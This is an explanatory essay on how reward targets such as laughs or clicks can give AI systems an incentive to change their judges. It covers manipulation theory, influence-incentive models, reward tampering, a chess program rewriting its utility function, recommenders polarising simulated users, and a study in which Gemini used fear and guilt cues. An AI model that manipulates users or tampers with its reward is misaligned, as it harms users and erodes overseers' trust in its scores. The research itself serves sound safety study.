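In Klenk's own definition, a manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something and is indifferent to whether the method reveals any reasons for it. Good reasons may still exist. A parent who tricks a small child into going to bed, for example, may be right about bedtime, and Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. He originally called manipulation "careless influence", but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, when manipulators may plan with great care.

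*Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* applies the same idea to the algorithms that choose posts for social media feeds. The idea fits a laughter target just as well, because the reward is the same whether people laughed at something funny in the joke or because an actor beside them was laughing. But if a system trained on that target has aims at all, the definition seems to make everything it writes manipulative, including its best jokes. Indifference therefore describes well what is wrong with the target, but it doesn't help much in deciding which outputs to stop.

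Even clear manipulation isn't always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is reasonable to presume that manipulation is wrong unless the context removes that presumption, as it does for playing on emotions in drama or misdirection in a game. People go to the theatre to have their emotions played on. The same tactics may be wrong when used on people who haven't agreed to them.

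### Systems without clear intentions

Most of these accounts are about a person who manipulates deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out versions of an app and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest. It could settle on tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that manipulation needs no intention, and others would say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designer for not taking enough care.

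Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make the problem more manageable by separating incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. An analyst can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions, through a person's state of mind, to the reward. The analyst doesn't need to take a view about machine minds. A system that has the incentive may still never act on it, perhaps because it had too little data or training to learn how.

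Carroll and colleagues define intent in terms of planning. A system intends an influence if we can understand it as working out how the influence will affect its objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. A system that plays recorded laughter once while trying actions at random appears to have done so by accident, but if it hires actors to laugh after someone unplugs the loudspeakers, it appears to be planning. The test doesn't show whether the system is conscious, and the designers remain responsible either way.

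Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that open influence is persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. A father who guilt-trips his daughter to keep her from leaving is hard to fit into this scheme, because his influence is open and unwelcome but she is still free to go. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people can be mistaken about what a system does, and asking them whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

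Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People's tastes change anyway, often for the better, so their starting point is a poor baseline. An earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues was so broad that it could count a story that plays on the reader's emotions as harmful, as they acknowledged. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would remove the need to judge harm, but it would also classify a tutoring program as manipulative for changing what its students believe about mathematics.

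We can assess incentive, covertness and harm even when a system has no clear intentions, but we can assess intent only if some test of planning can substitute for it.

### Five cases

Two further questions help to apply these accounts. The first is whether the audience's response depends on the work, which a tester can check by changing the work and keeping everything else the same. The second is whether the response persists once people learn how the performer got it, which a tester can check by telling them. In the table below, only the answers for planted laughers draw on experiments. The rest are judgements about imagined cases.

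| Case | Does the response depend on the work? | Does it survive disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Laughing gas | No | The laughter does, but not the belief that the joke caused it |
| Planted laughers | Partly | Probably in a weaker form |
| Sentimental film | Yes | Often |
| Running joke | Yes, if the work is the whole act | Yes |
| New musical idiom | Yes, once listeners have learned it | Usually |

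If a theatre secretly released laughing gas, people would laugh whether or not the jokes were funny. This bypasses reason about as completely as anything could. It fits the trickery account slightly less well, because laughter that expresses nothing is not a mistaken emotion, though the audience may still leave with the false belief that the show was good. People told about the gas would keep laughing because the drug would still be working, so the disclosure test should be based on what they think of the jokes rather than on whether they are still laughing.

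Planted laughers give the audience false evidence that other people enjoyed the joke, so the trickery account explains well what is wrong with them. The experiments described earlier also suggest that disclosure would help, since listeners gave less weight to laughter they believed was recorded. A television laugh track is a harder case because most viewers know about it. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence would not call it manipulation, but it would count under Klenk's definition if the producers didn't care whether the laughter drew attention to anything funny.

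When a dog dies to slow violin music in a film, the work itself makes viewers cry. They can see exactly how the scene is meant to produce tears, and many cry anyway. Because they chose to watch, the complaint that the story doesn't merit the tears is more plausible than the critics' charge of manipulation. A system trained to maximise tears might produce hundreds of these films without doing anything to its audience except show them. Neither question in the table would reveal a problem, because the fault lies in using tears to measure quality. A second viewing, as Hume recommends, might be a better test of quality.

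Suppose a comedian mentions a lost umbrella five times in an hour, and the sixth mention gets the biggest laugh of the night. Someone who had just walked in wouldn't find it funny, because the joke depends on the earlier mentions. The comedian has changed the audience, but openly and through the act, so it would be strange to call this manipulation. Scoring one line at a time could still mislead a developer, because the umbrella line would look like the best in the show. The developer has to decide before the test whether the work being scored is the line, the act or a whole series.

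A composer who teaches listeners a new idiom permanently changes their taste. Hume would approve, because he thought practice helps people notice separate merits and faults where they once had only a vague impression. This suggests a way to distinguish education from habit. Listeners who have learned something should be able to tell good pieces in the idiom from bad ones, including pieces by other composers. If they just rate everything by this composer higher, the change has improved the composer's ratings more than the listeners' judgement.

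Asking listeners whether they approve of the change is less conclusive. Under Hibbard's proposal to judge the future by people's present values, the composer would get no credit from listeners who dislike the idiom now. But their later approval is suspect, because it comes from the taste the composer gave them. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they would like to be influenced and afterwards whether they approve, but accept that this still requires value judgements.

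### Manipulative cues and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured manipulative methods separately from their results. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, and counts this as a harm in itself, whatever the person ends up believing or doing. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it would not cover manipulation that only wins a few undeserved laughs.

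The study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. For half of these participants, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative cues, and for the other half they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Afterwards, all participants stated their views again and chose whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

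Another model then searched the replies about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not. The model that wrote the replies therefore sometimes used these cues merely because it had a persuasive goal.

The extra cues did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model had more effect than the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. But the instruction to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views about investments and led more people to switch supplements. Akbulut and colleagues also compared conversations with and without particular cues. After correcting an error in their first analysis, they found that people were less likely to move towards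 the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings.

These correlations don't show what caused the changes. The model may have used guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The comparison between the two versions doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Whether a model succeeds doesn't show whether it manipulated anyone, so a developer also has to examine its method.

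The list of cues would need changes before anyone used it on fiction, because readers choose horror stories for their appeal to fear and thrillers for their false urgency. A better sign of manipulation is a cue meant to raise the score instead of to tell the story. A ghost that frightens the reader is part of the story, but a note on the last page saying that the author will lose her home without a five-star rating appeals to guilt and could raise the score of any story.

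## When a target rewards changing the judge

Before training anything, a developer can work out whether a target rewards influence, because this depends only on how the system's possible actions affect its reward. A laughter target may reward teaching an audience a catchphrase, even if no system has tried it and the audience wouldn't mind.

### Two paths from a choice to its reward

Suppose a system chooses what to perform and earns one point of reward for each laugh. Its choice affects the reward in two ways, which the laugh count does not distinguish. It determines the joke people hear, and it can also change the audience's mood, expectations or taste, which makes them laugh more or less at what they hear.

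A system could also bypass the audience by altering the microphone or the count. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when a system gains by tampering with the process that produces its reward. Changing the judge is harder to rule out than this kind of tampering, because a performer always has some effect on an audience.

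*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives exact rules for the causal diagrams mentioned earlier, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In one example, a recommender chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. For instance, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

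They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, such as the user's opinions, if its effect on that variable changes its expected reward under every best strategy. "Instrumental" means that controlling the variable is only a means to the reward. They isolate this effect with a thought experiment. In a comedy version, the joke stays the same, but the audience has the taste that a different act would have left it with. If the expected number of laughs changes, the audience's taste is a means of controlling the reward.

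If no path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward, this incentive cannot exist, whatever the numbers. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, since some numbers would produce it and others might not.

A system can have an incentive to change its audience only in ways that its decisions can affect. A recommender would benefit from choosing the opinions users arrive with, but they formed those opinions before it chose any posts. Likewise, a comedy system has no control over people's taste before its first show, but that show can affect the taste they bring to the second.

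The main limit of these diagrams, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that they don't show which of two incentives is stronger. The joke also lies on a path to the reward, so the system has an incentive to improve its jokes as well as to change the audience. Comparing the two incentives requires numerical estimates of how much reward each action would bring.

### A model of a judge who can change

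*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a model that includes those numbers. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. It then replaces the single fixed rule for calculating the reward with a different rule for each state of mind the judge might be in.

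At each step, the world outside the judge is in a state s. For a comedy system, s might include which shows it has already performed. The judge is in a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects the judge's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action a, and both s and θ may then change, with probabilities that depend on s, θ and a. A reward function R_θ returns the score that a judge in state θ would give to what happened. The same show can therefore score 2 with one audience and 9 with another, or with the same audience a month later.

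As a baseline for influence, Carroll and colleagues use a strategy that always does nothing. They give three definitions:

- The *natural evolution* of the judge is how θ would change over time if the system did nothing. Because chance may play a part, it is a set of probabilities for the different courses θ could take.
- A strategy *influences* the judge if it makes those probabilities different.
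- A target has an *influence incentive* if every best strategy under it influences the judge.

Under this definition, a target has no influence incentive if even one of the best strategies leaves the judge unchanged. A system might still happen to learn one that changes the judge.

It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A comedy system could stay silent or perform its usual set, but the usual set may also change the audience. In one of their examples, a recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which also measures changes in preferences against a baseline, says the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context.

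An influence incentive also differs from an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. A system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible gains nothing from changing anyone's taste, so it has no instrumental control incentive on taste. But if random behaviour changes people's tastes, every best strategy influences them, so the system has an influence incentive.

There is some reason to prefer the broader definition. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a simulated recommender that earned one point per click and could change what its users liked. Removing its incentive to control their preferences made those preferences drift less, but was not enough to make the system safe.

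### Scoring each moment by the current judge

Because different judges may score the same show differently, a developer has to decide whose score counts. The *real-time objective* uses the judge's state at each step. Over H steps, the system tries to maximise

R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

with one term for each step, where θ₀ is the judge's state at the start, θ₁ the state one step later, and so on. H is the horizon, the number of steps of reward that the system takes into account.

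Developers can adopt this objective without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues point out that they do so whenever they use reinforcement learning to train a recommender to maximize total clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Counting laughs has the same effect, because each laugh reflects what the audience finds funny at the time. This sounds fair because people seem best placed to judge a moment while they are living through it.

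But the system's earlier actions help determine who those people are. It can increase the sum by giving better shows to the audience it has or by turning that audience into one that laughs more easily, and the objective rewards both equally.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one earns −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. The best strategy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

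The same problem arises for a system that can rewrite its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug that lets it change its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. If the program scores each future moment by whatever function it will have then, it does best by installing one that gives every outcome the highest score. If it foresees how the change would affect its play and scores the future by its present function, it leaves the function alone. A system rewarded for an audience's future laughter has the same incentive to change the audience, though an audience is harder to change than code.

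### The catchphrase example

Suppose a comedy system performs a series of shows for the same people. Carefully written jokes get 6 laughs a show. The system can instead repeat a catchphrase until the audience learns to laugh at it, which gets 2 laughs in each of the first two shows and 9 in every later show. Assume that the trained audience would still give written jokes 6 laughs, and that its new taste lasts.

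In the model, s is the number of drilling shows so far, and θ changes from the original taste to the trained taste after the second one. Over H shows, written jokes earn 6H laughs. Drilling earns 2 + 2 + 9(H − 2) = 9H − 14 laughs if H is at least 2.

| Shows (H) | Written jokes | Catchphrase | Catchphrase, by the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 22 | 8 |
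| 5 | 30 | 31 | 10 |
| 6 | 36 | 40 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 76 | 20 |

Written jokes get more laughs over four shows, 24 to 22, but the catchphrase gets more over five, 31 to 30. Mixing the two doesn't help, because starting the drilling later leaves fewer shows at 9 laughs, and stopping after one drilling show wastes the laughs given up for it. The target therefore has an influence incentive only with five or more shows, when the single best strategy changes the audience's taste.

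The last column scores the catchphrase by the audience's original taste, when each catchphrase show was worth 2 laughs. Ten catchphrase shows are then worth 20 laughs, and ten shows of written jokes are worth 60. The catchphrase beats the written jokes by 16 on the system's own target, even though the original audience would have found it a third as funny.

These numbers don't show that the original taste was better, since a composer teaching listeners a new idiom could get exactly the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make this point by pairing Bob's example with a mathematically identical one. An AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise, and once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges. Most people would side with Bob's original self and might well side with Diana's later one, so no rule based only on the scores can give the answer they want in both cases.

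### Laughs from different audiences

One defence of the real-time objective is that an audience that laughs 76 times has a better time than one that laughs 60 times, whatever it used to like. According to Carroll and colleagues, this defence assumes that we can add up a person's wellbeing over time and that a point of wellbeing is worth the same for one version of the person as for another. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A developer who uses a laugh count makes both, often without noticing.

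Another of their examples, put in comedy terms, has an odd result. A cold audience gives 5 laughs to a set of jokes and none to a warm-up routine. A warmed-up audience gives 25 to the jokes and 20 to the routine. The routine leaves the audience warm for the next slot, and jokes leave it cold. Over ten slots, starting with a cold audience, jokes alone earn 50 laughs. Performing the warm-up nine times and then one set of jokes earns 185, the most possible, even though the audience in either mood would rather hear jokes in every slot.

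The target therefore recommends something that no version of the judge prefers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) warns of a similar result for systems that learn what people want while acting on it. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if the system can push it towards a goal the system prefers. The system may then follow a strategy that is certain to do worse than an alternative by every goal it is considering.

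### What happens over long horizons

The catchphrase wins in the long run because the loss from it is fixed while the gain keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind under simple conditions. There are finitely many situations and actions, and the result of each action is certain. The judge has two possible states. The system can move the judge from the original state to the other by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the judge never changes back.

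Suppose some strategy earns a higher long-run average reward per step with the changed judge than the system could earn while leaving the judge alone. By the theorem, every best strategy under the real-time objective then changes the judge if the horizon is long enough.

In the proof, reaching the changed judge takes a limited number of steps, so it can reduce the reward by only a limited amount. The higher average then adds at least a fixed amount for every further step, which eventually outweighs any such loss. In the catchphrase example, the averages are 9 and 6, and over H shows the catchphrase leads by 3H − 14.

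Drilling the audience may take a very long time to win. If the trained audience gave 6.1 laughs a show instead of 9, drilling would win only from the 83rd show onward. Few acts play to the same people that often, but a social media feed may reach the same user thousands of times.

The higher average is also necessary. In one of the paper's examples, influence earns 1 point at every step, while leaving the judge alone earns a small fraction of a point at first and then alternately 2 and 0 points. Both average 1 in the long run. However long the horizon, influence is best when the number of steps is odd, and leaving the judge alone is best when it is even.

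### Three effects of the horizon

The theorem might suggest that developers should keep horizons short, and some researchers have recommended this. Others have suggested longer horizons to remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects the horizon can have.

The horizon limits the kinds of influence a system can use. If developers train a system on one show at a time, it can't carry out a plan that takes two shows, so it never learns whether training an audience in one show would increase its reward in the next. Lengthening the horizon adds new kinds of influence without removing the old ones.

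The horizon also determines whether influencing the audience gains more laughs than it loses. A system with a horizon of three or four shows could teach the catchphrase and get extra laughs from it for a show or two, but it would lose laughs overall. The same plan produces a net gain with a horizon of five.

Finally, the horizon determines whether the system takes later effects into account. Clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers, attracts clicks but gradually makes readers trust the site less. A recommender with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait because it counts only the immediate reward. A longer horizon can make honest headlines the better strategy, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

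Clickbait differs from the catchphrase because the recommender doesn't benefit from the change in its audience: readers' loss of trust is a side effect of the recommender's pursuit of clicks. Rewarding only short-term results removes the incentive to make the judge more generous, but also any reason to avoid making the judge less receptive later.

A one-step system can also gain by influencing the judge if the judge changes within the step. If a step is a whole show, a warm-up routine at the start can get more laughs for the jokes that follow. Everitt and colleagues' recommender makes only one decision, but the diagram still contains a path through the user's opinions.

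These effects can make influence worthwhile only over a middle range of horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' numerical examples, leaving the judge alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing the judge loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on, as if the audience were tiring of a catchphrase. Influence is the better strategy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. It is worse at 5 steps because it has not yet made up for the early losses, and at 16 because the later steps have used up the gain.

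A developer therefore can't remove every incentive to influence users by adjusting the time horizon. Lengthening it to stop clickbait might let a recommender learn to increase its reward by building addictive habits, which take longer to form.

The horizon isn't always obvious, either, because it can be much shorter than the system's working life. A comedy system that plans four shows ahead, and replans before every show, will never start drilling, even if it performs for years. If it plans five shows ahead, it will start at once.

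A system that seems to consider only the next step can also have a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction covers what the user will watch afterwards. Each time the developers retrain the predictor on the results of its own recommendations, the system gets closer to the strategy a long-horizon learner would find. This requires accurate predictions and fairly stable conditions, so real recommenders may fall well short of that strategy.

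### When better jokes are the best strategy

The obvious objection is that a system which wants laughs should simply write better jokes. The arithmetic of the catchphrase shows when this is right. Suppose written jokes earn q laughs a show, and drilling earns d laughs in each of k shows and p laughs a show after that. Drilling wins when

(p − q)(H − k) > (q − d)k.

The left side is what the system gains once the audience has changed, and the right side is what it gives up beforehand. In the original example, the inequality becomes 3(H − 2) > 8.

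q is higher when quality is easier to achieve. If the system could write jokes that earned 7 laughs instead of 6, drilling would not win until the eighth show, and if the jokes earned 9, it would never win. k is higher when judges are slower to change. If the audience took six shows to learn the catchphrase, drilling would not win until the fifteenth show. d is lower when influencing the judges means giving up more laughs in the meantime. If the drilling shows earned no laughs, drilling would win from the seventh show.

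As long as the new taste lasts and p is greater than q, a stubborn audience and the laughs lost while drilling only delay the point at which influence earns more laughs overall. A taste that wears off can remove the incentive. Suppose the audience tires of each catchphrase and needs two more drilling shows to learn another. If it tires after two good shows, each round of four shows earns 22 laughs, against 24 for written jokes, so drilling never earns more overall. If it tires after three, each round of five earns 31 against 30, and the incentive returns.

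Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study a similar choice between improving and gaming a test score in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their example, a student has limited time, and the teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both scores, while cheating on the test raises only the test score and copying answers raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. To match an hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which takes 20 minutes longer. Although cheating or copying is the fastest way to raise either score alone, the teacher can weight the two scores so that the student does best by spending all the time studying.

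If an hour of cheating or copying counted for 5 instead, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this case no grading scheme that gives higher grades for higher scores can get the student to study at all. The teacher needs to be sure that the student can't get the same scores with less effort by doing something other than studying.

A laughter target has only one score, so the condition is much stricter. In their model, if an hour spent on cues or on training the audience produces more laughs than an hour of writing, no reward that rises with laughs will make it best to spend any time writing. A second measure would help only if good jokes raised both measures and each available trick raised only one.

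That model makes the choice more extreme than it would be in a theatre, because it treats each hour of cheating as worth the same amount of studying, however much the student has already cheated. A system that plays recorded laughter soon runs out of punchlines to play it after, and can then gain more only by doing something else, such as improving the jokes. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who need a passing score and can either improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate their results, which takes less effort but is risky. When improving takes little effort, people far from the pass mark improve, but those just short of it still manipulate. When improving takes enough effort, everyone who does either one manipulates. Similarly, a system that needed 50 laughs might get 48 by writing jokes and the last two by cueing the audience.

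A system can often write the best jokes it can and also warm up the audience. If the warm-up adds even one laugh and has no drawback, every best strategy includes it, so the target has an influence incentive even though the jokes are excellent. The objection succeeds only if influence adds nothing once the jokes are good. In the experiments described earlier, that was roughly true of recorded laughter but not of laughter from people in the room.

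## The same incentive in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos each user of a platform sees. They can reach the same people often enough for a slow change in taste to raise the system's score. Most large platforms base that score on engagement, which the researcher Jonathan Stray, in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press), calls the dominant way of selecting content. For example, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

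A recommender selects works that people have already made, while a creative system makes new ones. A recommender therefore can't write a post designed to change one user's taste, but it can search for a similar one among what may be millions of existing posts, using a record of what each user did after seeing earlier ones. The incentive is the same for both systems, because both earn reward from the response of people whose tastes their choices can change. Evidence about recommenders can help show whether systems learn to use that incentive, but it is less informative about how effective a system that writes its own material would be at changing tastes.

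### Incentives that training can hide

In 2020 the question was still mostly theoretical. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a system learns to improve its score by changing the people or data it has to predict. They use three terms:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
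- It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. Driving away unpredictable readers would improve the score, so the recommender has an incentive to do it. If training uses only the current click, the recommender may never learn that its choice of articles affects who visits next week, and the incentive stays hidden. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

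Krueger and colleagues designed two tests so simple that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed. In one, the system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later.

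The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the system plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the system's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers told the system to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Despite the name, cooperating is the unwanted behaviour in this test, because the system gives up reward now to change the situation it will face later, as the comedy system does when it drills a catchphrase.

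Systems given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among systems while they are learning. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the highest-scoring fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still aimed only at its current reward, but one that happened to cooperate was in a better position when the outer loop compared scores, so the outer loop was more likely to copy it. With large populations, the systems often failed the tests.

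The same thing could happen on a platform whose recommender predicts only the next click. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run A/B tests, which give different users different ranking algorithms, and look for the one that brings the most users back. An engineer who keeps that algorithm acts as an outer loop with a horizon of weeks, even if none of the algorithms optimizes that far ahead.

An outer loop wasn't always necessary for cooperation. The researchers also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, and set it to ignore future rewards. It still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and was rewarded, while most of its defection followed defection and was punished. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, so setting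 a short horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, in which several learners work in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at each step. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so the outer loop is less likely to favour it. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. However, with only ten learners and very frequent selection, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

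Context swapping worked less well on a simulated news site, where putting an article at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Across 20 matched pairs of trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and context swapping did not prevent this.

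The researchers programmed articles to change readers, so some change was expected. The important result is the extra change that came with the outer loop of population-based training. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. A weak system may therefore appear safe only because it hasn't yet learned to act on the incentive.

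### A recommender that polarises simulated users

Krueger and colleagues used a small neural network and an unusual training method. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first posted in 2021) studies reinforcement learning, which platforms such as Facebook had begun to use for recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes people's opinions to get more engagement from them later.

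Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they simplified it heavily.

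The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It began by showing articles that revealed which side the user was on. Then, for roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly showed articles from the user's own side, which now drew more clicks. It treated left-wing and right-wing users in opposite ways, and showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, the kind of articles that user already liked. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

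The condition for the catchphrase to win explains why this can increase clicks. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. If the recommender first shows *k* right-wing articles, after which the user clicks on left-wing ones at the maximum rate of 75%, it gets 0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*) clicks. This is more than 12 as long as *k* is no more than 16, so the recommender could fill half the session with articles the user mostly ignores and still get more clicks.

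In the simulation, tampering increased the reward only slightly. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps, then stayed with whichever source had done best, received similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a safer strategy was nearly as good. But it also means that a developer who noticed the problem could have avoided it with little loss of reward.

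The researchers deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best strategy given enough training. Commercial systems use deep neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an engagement target rewards than of what a large recommender would learn.

### Predicting changes in taste before deployment

Before releasing a recommender, a developer would like to know how it will change its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting these changes from records of what users saw and chose under earlier recommenders. They train a model to infer a user's current tastes from past choices and predict the user's next choice. The model can then be used to simulate a user's response to a new recommender. The recommender offers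 some items, the simulated user chooses one, the simulated user's tastes change, and the process repeats.

The experiments used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true tastes to check a prediction. The simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those tastes. One recommender maximised engagement over a long horizon, and another considered only the next step. A third had a long horizon but also earned reward for items that users would have liked with their initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

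The table gives the average scores. In each of the first three columns, the chosen items are scored by different tastes. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

| Recommender | Actual tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

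The long-horizon recommender did 35% worse on the total than the one-step recommender, which did 40% worse than the one with the penalty. On engagement alone, the long-horizon recommender did best and the one with the penalty did worst. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen the long-horizon recommender, which moved users furthest from their original tastes.

The recommender with the penalty had an advantage, because its training rewarded exactly what the total measures. It also achieved 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon system, which a company might not accept.

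The prediction method ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worst one was. When the researchers used the learned model for both training and evaluation, they estimated totals of 7.17 for the long-horizon recommender and 15.15 for the one with the penalty. The true totals were 3.36 and 15.52, so the estimate for the more harmful recommender was about twice its true total. The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

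These simulations show that a recommender can learn to change its users when doing so raises its score. In each one, the researchers specified how users change. Whether this also happens on real platforms depends on three separate findings, which people often conflate: that engagement differs from what users say they want, that feeds change users, and that a recommender changes users because doing so raises its score.

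### Engagement and what users say they want

There is good evidence that what users engage with sometimes differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each tweet.

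Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets, they preferred the recent ones to the algorithm's by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, and these made users feel worse about that side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Judging by time spent would therefore overstate how much users preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and would wrongly suggest that they preferred its choices of political tweets.

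*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) traces this kind of gap to the assumption that people's behaviour reveals what they want. Many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. On this account, a company that sincerely wanted to make its users happy could still fail if it inferred their wishes from their clicks.

Asking users instead also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by users' answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

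All of this can happen without the algorithm changing anyone. A person can click on an infuriating tweet, regret it and have the same tastes the next day.

### Feeds that change their users

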